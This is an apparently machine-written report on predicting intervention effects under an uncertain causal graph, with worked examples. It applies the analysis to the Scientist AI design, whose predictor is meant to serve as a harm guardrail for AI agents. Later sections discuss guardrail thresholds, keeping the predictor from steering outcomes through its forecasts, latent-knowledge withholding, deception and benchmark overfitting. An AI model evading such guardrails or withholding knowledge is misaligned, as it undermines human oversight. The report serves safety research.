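# Consistency of causal predictions when the causal graph is uncertain

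## What does it mean to be uncertain about a causal graph?

A causal prediction is a claim about what would happen if someone changed part of a system, such as how long a headache would last if a doctor fixed the dose of aspirin, or how many people would find work if a government enrolled them in a training programme. Researchers usually derive such predictions from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They seldom know the graph for certain. Experts disagree about it, and the data often fit several graphs equally well, even though those graphs may imply very different effects for the same action. This report covers how a predictor should answer causal questions when the graph is uncertain, and how its answers to different questions should fit together. The problem is old in statistics and biology, and has recently come up in AI safety, where Yoshua Bengio and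 colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would spread its probability over rival explanations of the world and have no goals of its own.

### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. Heckerman (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, uses a car as an example. The battery and the fuel supply are the parents of "the car starts", which is the only parent of "the car moves". No arrow runs from the battery to "the car moves" because a flat battery stops the car from moving only by stopping it from starting.

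Arrows carry no numbers. For those, each variable needs a mechanism, the rule by which its parents and chance together produce its value. A structural causal model writes the rule as an equation. In the notation of Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, it reads

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for a noise term independent of all the others. A coarser description replaces the equation with a table of conditional probabilities, P(xᵢ | paᵢ). A causal graph together with its mechanisms, in either form, makes a causal model.

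The equations hold more information than the tables, but the extra information matters only for counterfactual questions, which ask how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, given what actually happened. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. A player stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads and loses. Calling tails instead has no effect on the chance of winning, but on that flip it would have won the player $10,000. The conditional probabilities are enough to answer questions about the chance of winning.

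An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside. It cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Heckerman uses the example of a car to show how strict this definition is. Draining the battery fluid onto the ground sets the battery to "bad", because any further effects come about through the car's normal workings. Blowing up the car also ruins the battery, but it empties the fuel tank too, so it is not an intervention on the battery alone.

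Statisticians call the assumption that the other mechanisms stay unchanged "autonomy" or "modularity", and real systems can violate it. Wang and colleagues point out that giving patients a treatment may change their behaviour, or how they report the outcome, in ways the model omits.

### Seeing and doing

As long as nobody intervenes, the graph splits the joint distribution of all the variables into a product with one factor per variable:

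P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

The distribution under an intervention on one variable, xⱼ, follows from the same product. Drop the factor of the variable that someone sets, keep the rest, and insert the chosen value wherever xⱼ appears as a parent:

P(all other variables | do(xⱼ)) = ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

This is the truncated factorization. It also has older names, and *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists "g-formula" and "manipulated density" beside it. Wang and colleagues credit the formula to James Robins, who introduced it in 1986, before others independently rediscovered it.

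A question about the probability of an outcome under an intervention, P(y | do(x)), is a do-query. It can have a very different answer from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), and Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, work through a case with aspirin. Let z be the severity of a headache, t the dose a person takes and y how long the headache lasts. Severity affects both dose and duration, and dose affects duration, so the joint distribution is P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z). Setting the dose removes the middle factor. Summing over severity then gives the first line below, while the second gives the ordinary conditional probability:

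P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | t, z)

P(y | t) = Σ_z P(z | t) P(y | t, z)

Only the weight on severity differs. Seeing someone take a large dose tells us that their headache was probably severe, so P(z | t) shifts towards severe headaches. A doctor who assigns the dose without regard to severity learns nothing about severity from the dose. In the simulated population of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people who took more aspirin had longer headaches on average, although among people with similarly severe headaches, higher doses went with shorter ones. The formula can make even a drug with no effect appear to prolong headaches. When the researchers set the effect of aspirin to zero, expected duration still rose with the observed dose.

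### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

In the aspirin case the graph was given. Often the graph is uncertain, and observational data can reveal only a limited amount about it. A graph constrains observational data mainly by implying conditional independences, where two variables carry no further information about each other once certain other variables are known. Two graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent.

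In the chain A → B → C, A gives no further information about C once B is known. The same is true of the fork A ← B → C and of the chain with both arrows reversed. In the graph A → B ← C, however, A and C start out independent and generally become dependent once B is known. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, gives the general test for Markov equivalence, which goes back to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

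With only two variables, the test is easy to apply. X → Y and Y → X link the same pair, and neither has two arrows meeting at a variable, so they are equivalent. Deleu gives the example of weather and a barometer. Daily records show that high readings go with good weather, and an arrow in either direction can account for them. But pushing the needle up by hand does not improve the weather, and only the graph with the arrow from weather to barometer predicts this correctly. The choice between equivalent graphs is a matter of convenience if they are used only to describe correlations, but it changes the answers once they are used to predict the effects of interventions.

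### The posterior over graphs

Bayesian statistics expresses this kind of doubt as a probability for each candidate graph. The posterior over graphs combines a prior P(G), which reflects what is known before the data D arrive, with the marginal likelihood P(D | G), and then normalises:

P(G | D) = P(G) P(D | G) / Σ_G′ P(G′) P(D | G′)

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the graph, averaged over all the values that the mechanisms' parameters θ might take:

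P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) dθ

The averaging is important because, as Deleu notes, extra arrows can only improve the fit, so scoring each graph by its best-fitting parameters would always favour graphs with many arrows.

Heckerman carries out the calculation for a small medical problem. In one graph a hidden gene predisposes people to both heart disease and lung disease, and heart disease also causes lung disease. In the other, the gene is the only connection. Starting from equal priors, and after two patients who both have both diseases, the posterior is 0.51 for the first graph and 0.49 for the second. Two patients are very little evidence, and one would expect a few thousand more to help. Between Markov equivalent graphs they may not help at all. For two graphs A and B, Bayes' rule gives

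P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

and if both graphs assign the same marginal likelihood to every possible observational dataset, the last ratio is always 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however large the dataset. The condition bears the name likelihood equivalence in *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013), where it figures as an assumption that is reasonable for causal graphs in many domains. Heckerman finds it plausible where little is known about a domain, and less so for, say, a doctor with definite ideas about how one disease might bring on another.

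Without likelihood equivalence, observations can shift the odds between graphs, but not necessarily to certainty. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* for two variables with linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise of unknown variance. When an arrow exists, the posterior probability of its true direction converges to a constant below 1 as observations accumulate. That constant depends on how much prior density each graph places on the parameters that fit, and may be above or below one half. An observer cannot use it to find the direction, because whether it favors the true graph depends on the true parameters, which the observer does not know. When there is no arrow, observations do reveal this, and the probability left on the two wrong graphs shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. *Estimating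 Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for two discrete variables, finding that even infinitely many samples only make one structure more or less likely than another.

The exceptions all come from assuming more about the mechanisms. If effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, or if effects are non-linear and the noise is additive, observational data can in general identify the causal direction. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) makes a less strict assumption. Its prior treats the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect as independent of each other, which can favour one direction even when both graphs are flexible enough to fit any data. Because the assumption is less strict, the method has some probability of picking the wrong direction.

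Most of this work also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones. When that assumption is false, the posterior can favour incorrect graphs, which is worse than being undecided. For linear Gaussian networks, *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) derives a critical correlation, which depends on the sample size, above which hidden common causes begin to shift the posterior towards incorrect graphs.

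Experiments are the surest way to determine the direction of causation. If an experimenter sets X to different values and the probability of Y changes, X causes Y. Kuipers and Moffa (2022), in *The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference*, explain how to include such data in the marginal likelihood. When the experimenter sets a variable, that observation is left out of the score for the variable's own mechanism but still counts for all the others. A trial that sets X therefore contributes P(y | x) to the likelihood if the arrow runs from X to Y, and P(y) if it runs the other way, so the two likelihoods can differ. In the setting that Lungu and colleagues studied, the posterior converges on the true direction exponentially fast as interventional data are added.

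Besides the limits of the data, the number of possible graphs is a difficulty. Each pair of variables allows three possibilities (no arrow, or an arrow one way or the other), and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. Two variables give 3 graphs. Three variables give 27 combinations, of which 2 are cycles, leaving 25. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and 3,781,503 on six. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten variables and, according to Deleu, about 10⁷² on twenty. The sum in the denominator of the posterior runs over all of them, so researchers generally have to approximate it for more than a handful of variables.

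### An example with two graphs

Two binary variables are enough to show what is at stake. Let X and Y be two conditions that a doctor often finds in the same patients, and suppose that no hidden variable affects both. The observed frequencies are

P(x=1) = 0.5, P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.8, P(y=1 | x=0) = 0.2

Graph A is X → Y. Its factors are P(x) and P(y | x), which are the numbers given above. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.4 that a patient has both conditions, 0.4 that a patient has neither, and 0.1 for each condition alone.

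Graph B is Y → X, with factors P(y) and P(x | y). From the same joint distribution, P(y=1) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives P(x=1 | y=1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and P(x=1 | y=0) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With these numbers, graph B reproduces all four joint probabilities. A graph with no arrow could not reproduce them, because it would make X and Y independent.

Background knowledge, perhaps about which condition tends to appear first, gives graph A a weight of 0.6 and graph B a weight of 0.4. The two graphs assign the same probability to any collection of patient records, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weights stay the same no matter how many records are added.

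Uncertainty about the graph means not knowing which arrows exist. It is distinct from uncertainty about the parameters, the numbers in a given graph's mechanisms, such as whether P(y=1 | x=1) is 0.8 or 0.79. *Moment Matters* (2026) distinguishes the posterior over graphs from the joint posterior over graphs and parameters. More records would normally reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but the example treats them as known so that only the direction of the arrow is uncertain.

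Now suppose the doctor can bring about the first condition in a patient and wants to know P(y=1 | do(x=1)). Under graph A, the truncated factorization drops P(x) and keeps P(y | x), so the answer is P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.8. Under graph B, it drops P(x | y) and keeps P(y), so the intervention does not change the distribution of Y and the answer is P(y=1) = 0.5.

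## What does the Scientist AI design ask of its causal world model?

The doctor in the example has two answers to one question, 0.8 from graph A and 0.5 from graph B. The proposed Scientist AI would have to combine answers from every theory that could explain its data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. A world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories and weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the doctor's question, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

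### Theories and an inference machine

One of the main uses Bengio and colleagues plan for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail. An AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This estimate answers a do-query. Averaging over theories matters most when they disagree about harm. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may settle on either. Averaging keeps the possible harm in the estimate, at half the probability that the one theory gives it.

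A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each bit halves the probability, a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

Bengio and colleagues contrast this design with end-to-end training, in which a network learns to answer questions without forming explicit hypotheses. They draw an analogy to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. Similarly, they argue, learning how the world works should take far less data than learning to answer every question about it. The design would use real data to find the theories, and the inference machine could then train on as many synthetic cases as the theories can generate. However, any mistake in the theories would carry over into the synthetic cases.

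Bengio and colleagues point to GFlowNets as a way to sample the theories. These networks build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given reward. If the reward for a causal graph is its prior times its marginal likelihood, the samples follow the posterior, and nobody has to compute the sum over all graphs. Similar tools could help train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories that are short enough for a network much smaller than those of frontier AI, and have yet to show how far the methods scale.

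Bengio and colleagues expect approximation error and treat it as something that more computing reduces. At the global optimum of the training objective, every question has exactly one correct answer, so the machine cannot choose an answer for its effects. A real network will stop short of that optimum, so they propose confidence intervals around its probabilities to show how large the errors might be. They call handling these errors an important part of their research plan.

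### Statements, causal models and weights

A formal specification followed in June 2026. Its basic unit is the statement, a sentence that is definitely true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is not a statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Each statement has a statement-variable, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false.

The second form matters because most of the training data is text that people wrote, which may be false. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote, falsely, that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The system would record as a fact that Ptolemy wrote this, and treat the claim itself as an unobserved variable whose probability it has to infer.

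A causal model, W, is a structural causal model of these variables. There are too many variables to list all the equations, so W is a computer program that takes a variable as input and returns its equation. W is also a yes-or-no variable in its own right. If W = 1, all of its equations hold. A hypothesis about causes can therefore have a posterior probability just as a statement about the weather can. With P₀ for the prior and Dₙ for a dataset of n observations, the posterior is

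Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

and the weight of a causal model is Pₙ(W = 1).

These weights need more care than the ones in the two-graph example, where 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 because graphs A and B exclude each other. Two of the variables W can both equal 1 if their programs have different code but the same meaning, so the weights may add up to more than 1, and an average over them should count equivalent programs only once. The designers also mention a harder case, in which their framework cannot distinguish a model where a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds from one with the arrow reversed. Yet the two models give different predictions for the pounds if someone sets the kilograms from outside. The designers expect to need a richer formalism for such constraints, and leave it aside for now.

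Requirement 3.11, realizability, is that at least one causal model is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives the true probability distribution. In support, the designers argue that their language is very general, since programs of unlimited length can express any known scientific theory. But a correct W must also give the true probabilities for everything the statements describe. If no model does, more data can move the posterior towards wrong models, as can happen in ordinary causal discovery when there are hidden common causes.

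The data must also eventually carry all the information about W that observable facts contain. Even then, W can remain undetermined, just as patient records are not enough to tell graph A from graph B. Information about timing would help, because the specification rules out models in which an effect comes before its cause.

### The Predictor and its target

The inference machine reappears in the specification as the Predictor, Q. Given two statements x and y, it returns a number Q(y | x), its estimate of Pₙ(y | x). It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Requirement 3.34 says that training must minimise an objective J for which

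J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

so only the exact posterior reaches zero loss. The requirement describes what J must achieve and does not supply a formula. For an early implementation, the designers refer to work from 2022 by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, who used GFlowNets to sample causal graphs.

At zero loss, all of Q's answers come from one posterior, so they are consistent with one another. Above zero, the same total loss can come from many small, unrelated errors or from a few large ones in the same direction, so the total does not show how the errors are related. The designers say that, in practice, Q will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. Training can only bring the Predictor closer to the target posterior, which is consistent.

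Averaging over every unobserved statement is impossible, so a second network, the Explainer, selects which ones to use. For each question, it generates a small set of statements that might explain the matter, and can add a graph linking them. Q supplies the probabilities of those statements, and the system can average over several sets. If the question concerns someone's claim, the set must include a statement about whether the claim is true.

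The Explainer thus supplies fragments of a causal model, a few variables at a time. The sampling step doesn't ensure that the fragments for different questions belong to the same W, so agreement between them has to come from training. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio said that training would also push explanations to cohere with each other.

### The system's own predictions as interventions

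A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the system publishes a probability of 0.9 that a town will flood. An onlooker can infer that there is probably deep snow in the mountains, since the system had data on the snow. The forecast may also cause the town to raise its dykes, whereas it has no effect on the snow. If someone set the published number to 0.9 regardless of the data, it would not be evidence about the snow, just as an assigned dose of aspirin is not evidence about the headache.

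The specification keeps the two apart by giving the released number its own variable, Q̃(a | b), separate from the Predictor's internal estimate Q(a | b). Requirement 3.28 says that training must teach the Predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

that is, how probable y would be if the system released the number q in answer to the question about a and b. It also forbids any training signal from flowing back through Q̃ into Q, so that the Predictor does not learn to favour a forecast for its effects. The ban is part of a wider condition on training called consequence-invariance.

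Under Remark 3.29, inserting do(Q̃(a | b) = q) into a question may change the probabilities of future events but not those of past ones. This is because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it, and the specification excludes causal models in which a released prediction influences the system's training data. "Past" here covers those data, anything that could have caused them, and the causal models themselves, so releasing a forecast must leave every weight Pₙ(W = 1) unchanged.

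The rule is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. A Predictor could leave its estimate of the snow unchanged and still raise its estimate of the flood, as if the forecast were evidence of snow. To teach the difference, the designers suggest training on questions in do-notation generated from sampled pieces of causal graphs. They also suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions have effects, and adding the results to the training data.

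Sometimes a forecast changes the very event it is about. Bengio's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is an election in which people vote for whomever the AI names as the winner. The specification wants a released number to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

so that the forecast remains correct once its own effect has been counted. Suppose a candidate wins with probability 0.9 after any forecast above 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Then 0.9 and 0.1 both satisfy the equation. If voters rally to the underdog instead, so that the two probabilities swap places, no number does. The posterior is well defined either way, because each question states which forecast goes out. Choosing among consistent forecasts falls to the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. If no consistent forecast exists, the Scaffold can release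 the one with the smallest mismatch.

All of this depends on good answers to questions about forecasts that the system might never release. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

### Do-queries and the formal language

The specification formally defines only questions that consist of statements combined using "not" and "and". According to Remark 3.30, do(Q̃(a | b) = q) is not an expression in this language, so interventional questions are not yet part of the model.

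This weakens Requirement 3.34 in the case where Requirement 3.28 relies on it. The objective J compares Q with Pₙ on pairs of statements from the language, and the specification defines Pₙ(y | x) by conditioning. It gives Pₙ no value for a do-query, so even a loss of zero would not determine the Predictor's answers to do-queries. The language does contain the statement that the released number equals q, and the posterior can be conditioned on it. But conditioning treats the number as an observation instead of an intervention, so the number would again count as evidence about the snow.

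The gap affects the guardrail directly. For a harmful event H and a context c, the guardrail calculates how much releasing q would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with releasing nothing:

logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = no prediction))

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). If a release would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. The system withholds the prediction if the difference reaches a set threshold. Both terms are do-queries. The designers' safety argument requires training to cover such questions and counts them among the Predictor's permitted queries, although by Remark 3.30 the language cannot yet express them.

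The remark also suggests a fix, based on work by Donald Rubin and by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl. The fix adds a response variable that records how Y would react to each setting of X. In the doctor's example, this variable has four possible values: Y is always 1, Y is always 0, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. Under graph A, giving these values probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 reproduces the observed frequencies. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in the first and third cases, so the probability that Y would be 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Under graph B, Y does not react to X, so only the first two values are possible, each with probability 0.5, and the probability that Y would be 1 is 0.5. With the response variable included, "Y would be 1 if someone set X to 1" is an ordinary statement with a posterior probability of 0.68.

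To do this throughout, the designers would have to treat mechanisms as basic objects and build causal models into the same recursive definition that generates the statements. They leave that to future work. It looks feasible, and the weighted average of the causal models' answers is an obvious candidate for the correct answer to a do-query. For now, the specification requires the Predictor to answer do-queries correctly but doesn't formally define the correct answer.

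Requirement 3.28 is also limited to interventions on the system's own predictions, whereas the doctor wants to intervene on a patient. Each W contains the mechanisms needed to answer the doctor's question, and training on do-notation from sampled graphs could include such questions, but the requirement does not mention them.

### What exists so far

The most developed component is sampling causal graphs with GFlowNets, though only on small problems. The rest was largely a plan in spring 2026. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intended to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, using the new objective and data format, and to compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also intended to fine-tune larger existing models, which is much cheaper. The mathematical guarantees assume training from scratch, so they would not apply to the fine-tuned models, but Bengio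 hoped to show that deception declines as fine-tuning continues. In early experiments, most of the open-weight models the team tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their makers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces capability.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. A full causal world model is among their ultimate aims. Until then, the causal knowledge would be implicit in the Predictor, and the network that proposes explanations would extract the relevant parts. The formal specification reports no experiments. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and it leaves corrections for finite amounts to later work.

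### Objections

Some critics doubt that such a system could learn causes at all. Observational data cannot determine a causal graph without causal assumptions, and the design doesn't let the system run the experiments that would determine it. Defenders reply that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe something as a cause. Bengio adds that the system can learn from records of any agent's actions and their consequences, so it can use experiments without performing them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when the records support two theories equally, the system would average over them rather than seek an experiment to distinguish them. This rebuts the charge that the system must get the causes wrong, but in the doctor's case the answer of 0.68 still depends on prior weights that no amount of patient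 records will correct.

Another doubt is whether the system would reveal everything it has learned. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio concedes that the design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what a person would say. He holds that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. This assurance covers only what the system can put into natural-language statements. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, also reports the more practical doubts that the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper and might arrive too late to matter.

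Much of the criticism concerns agency. Critics say the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. For example, a network that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. They also doubt the paper's claim that a powerful hypothesis generator would lack situational awareness, since it could form hypotheses about itself. Requirement 3.28 is a partial concession on this point, because it has the Predictor model the effects of its own outputs. Defenders reply to the first criticism that agency is a matter of degree and depends on training. A system that learns only from the accuracy of its outputs seems less likely to become an agent than one that learns from the results of long chains of actions.

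Bengio has since put less emphasis on the distinction between the two. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that the earlier presentations, which focused on non-agentic predictors, could have been better, and that LawZero's programme now includes an agent. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and choose accordingly.

Such an agent needs more accurate causal answers than a person who asks a single question, because it picks the action with the best predicted result and so tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that optimisation against an overconfident model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. To address this, Bengio proposes training the agent and its guardrail as one network, and keeping the agent from optimising hard wherever the guardrail is unsure.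 The network would then need reliable estimates of its own error on do-queries, but the specification has not yet defined the exact answer to those queries.

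## Why should the answer to a do-query be an average over graphs?

The doctor's answer of 0.68 is an average over graphs A and B, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This kind of average, called a posterior mixture, follows from the ordinary rules of probability and one assumption about actions.

### Deriving the posterior mixture

Suppose that exactly one of the candidate graphs is true. The law of total probability then splits the probability of an outcome into one term for each graph:

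P(y | do(x), D) = Σ_G P(G | do(x), D) · P_G(y | do(x), D)

The last factor is the answer that graph G gives by itself. If the data leave the graph's parameters θ uncertain, this answer is also an average, over P(θ | G, D). The other factor is the probability of G for someone who has the data and knows that an intervention is about to set X to x.

The assumption is that acting neither changes which graph is true nor reveals anything about it:

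P(G | do(x), D) = P(G | D)

Substituting this into the sum gives the posterior mixture,

P(y | do(x), D) = Σ_G P(G | D) · P_G(y | do(x), D)

which Dhir and colleagues call the posterior interventional distribution.

The assumption can hold even when the decision to act draws on knowledge missing from the original data. Suppose a senior colleague has seen unpublished trial results and tells the doctor to go ahead. The instruction is evidence that the intervention works, so it belongs in D with everything else the doctor has observed. Once D includes the instruction, carrying out the intervention provides no further evidence.

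Mlodozeniec and colleagues arrive at the same assumption without do-notation. Their paper takes up a long-running disagreement between Judea Pearl, who holds that causal questions need more than the vocabulary of statistics, and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thinks that causal diagrams complicate ordinary statistical problems. They argue that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough, provided that the model covers the intervention as well as the data. In their aspirin example, the model describes two worlds. In one, people choose their own doses, and in the other, someone assigns the dose t*. The worlds share the parameters θ, so data from the observed world inform predictions about the other. With stars for the world in which someone intervenes, the joint distribution is

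P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ | θ) P(tᵢ | zᵢ, θ) P(yᵢ | tᵢ, zᵢ, θ) · P(z* | θ) q(t*) P(y* | t*, z*, θ)

The factor for the assigned dose, q(t*), does not contain θ, so ordinary conditioning on the assigned dose leaves the probabilities of θ unchanged. If the graph is also unknown, the two worlds share both the graph and θ, and the same calculation gives the posterior mixture. On this view, do-notation is shorthand for building the second world from the first.

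This makes do-queries subject to the same rules of probability as any other question, but they still require causal assumptions about which mechanisms the two worlds share. Data from the observed world cannot determine this.

### Why the action leaves the weights alone

In the doctor's case, a predictor that mistook the action for an observation would still have the right weights, because both graphs give P(x=1) = 0.5. The mistake shows up when the candidate models disagree about how often X occurs by itself. Take two equally likely causal models, both with an arrow from X to Y:

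| | P(x=1) | P(y=1 \| do(x=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If someone sets X to 1, the probability of y=1 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Suppose a predictor instead treats x=1 as an observation. That observation is nine times as likely under model 1, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of model 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the answer becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. That answer would be correct if x=1 had occurred without intervention. Each model's prediction is the same in both calculations, so the whole error of 0.24 comes from the weights.

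Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe this error in systems that learn by imitation. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and suggest that it contributes to language models repeating their own earlier mistakes as facts.

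Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. They show that P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where θ is the location of the prize and a is the action. They also point out that this equality depends on the causal structure. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the action would determine θ. Similarly, for graph weights to stay the same under an intervention, the graph must not be an effect of the action. That is usually a safe assumption, but it fails if the intervention changes the mechanisms.

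### Dependency hypotheses

Philosophers found the same rule while asking how people should make decisions. In *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980), written in May 1972, Robert Stalnaker imagined a man deciding whether to smoke. The man considers two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer in some cases, or a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker argued that the man should use the probability that he would get cancer if he were to smoke, instead of the probability of cancer among people who smoke.

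David Lewis turned this into a general formula in an article of 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains his central term, the dependency hypothesis, as a maximally specific proposition about how the things a person cares about depend causally on what the person does now. With K for such a hypothesis and V for the value of performing act A if K is true, the expected utility of A is

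U(A) = Σ_K P(K) V(A, K)

Non-causal decision theory, also called evidential decision theory, uses P(K | A) instead of P(K). Lewis objected in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis, 1988, reprint) that this recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people choose acts because those acts would be good signs about matters outside their control.

The posterior mixture is a special case of Lewis's formula. If outcome y is worth 1 and every other outcome 0, then V(A, K) is the probability of y when act A is performed and K is true, and Lewis's sum is the mixture. In the example with two equally likely models, Lewis's weights give 0.5 and the evidential weights give 0.74. When X and Y are binary and the outcome is fully determined, the dependency hypotheses are the four values of the response variable that the Scientist AI designers would add to their formal language.

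Brian Skyrms proposed a similar formula in 1980. His hypotheses describe everything relevant that lies outside the person's influence, which would include which graph is true. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two formulas agree under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that a hypothesis of either kind, together with the act, fixes the chances of the outcomes.

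Not everyone accepts the rule as a guide to choice. The best-known counterexample is Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under Lewis's formula, the person should take both boxes, since the prediction is already made. Critics reply that people who take only one box end up richer. Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, defends a compromise in which the person should ignore an act's evidence that the world is good, but give some weight to its evidence that the act itself can improve the world.

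The two sides of this argument disagree about which probability should guide a decision, but they can agree on the answer to the do-query. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y among the people whom a randomised trial assigns to x. If a coin toss decides who gets x=1, the result of the toss is not evidence about which model is true, so an evidential decision theorist would also forecast 0.5 for that trial.

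### Learning from the outcome

Although the action says nothing about the graph, its outcome does. Ortega and colleagues compare the two ways of updating on an action a and its result o:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second line leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence from the action, and keeps the evidence from its result. The same rule applies with a graph in place of θ.

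Suppose the doctor wants the second condition to occur, so that y=1 counts as a success, and the first patient under do(x=1) is a success. Graph A gave this a probability of 0.8 and graph B 0.5, so the new weight of graph A is

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48 / 0.68 = 0.706

The prediction for the next patient rises to 0.706 × 0.8 + 0.294 × 0.5 = 0.712. A failure would have lowered the weight of graph A to 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375 and the next prediction to about 0.61. Before the result is known, the expected new weight of graph A is 0.68 × 0.706 + 0.32 × 0.375 = 0.6, the same as the old one. The doctor can expect to learn something from the experiment but cannot expect it to raise or lower the weight on average.

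Even a small experiment can change the weights a lot. With ten patients, the weight of graph A is about 0.91 after eight successes and about 0.14 after five.

It also follows that the doctor cannot multiply 0.68 by itself to find the probability of two successes. The correct figure is

0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.484

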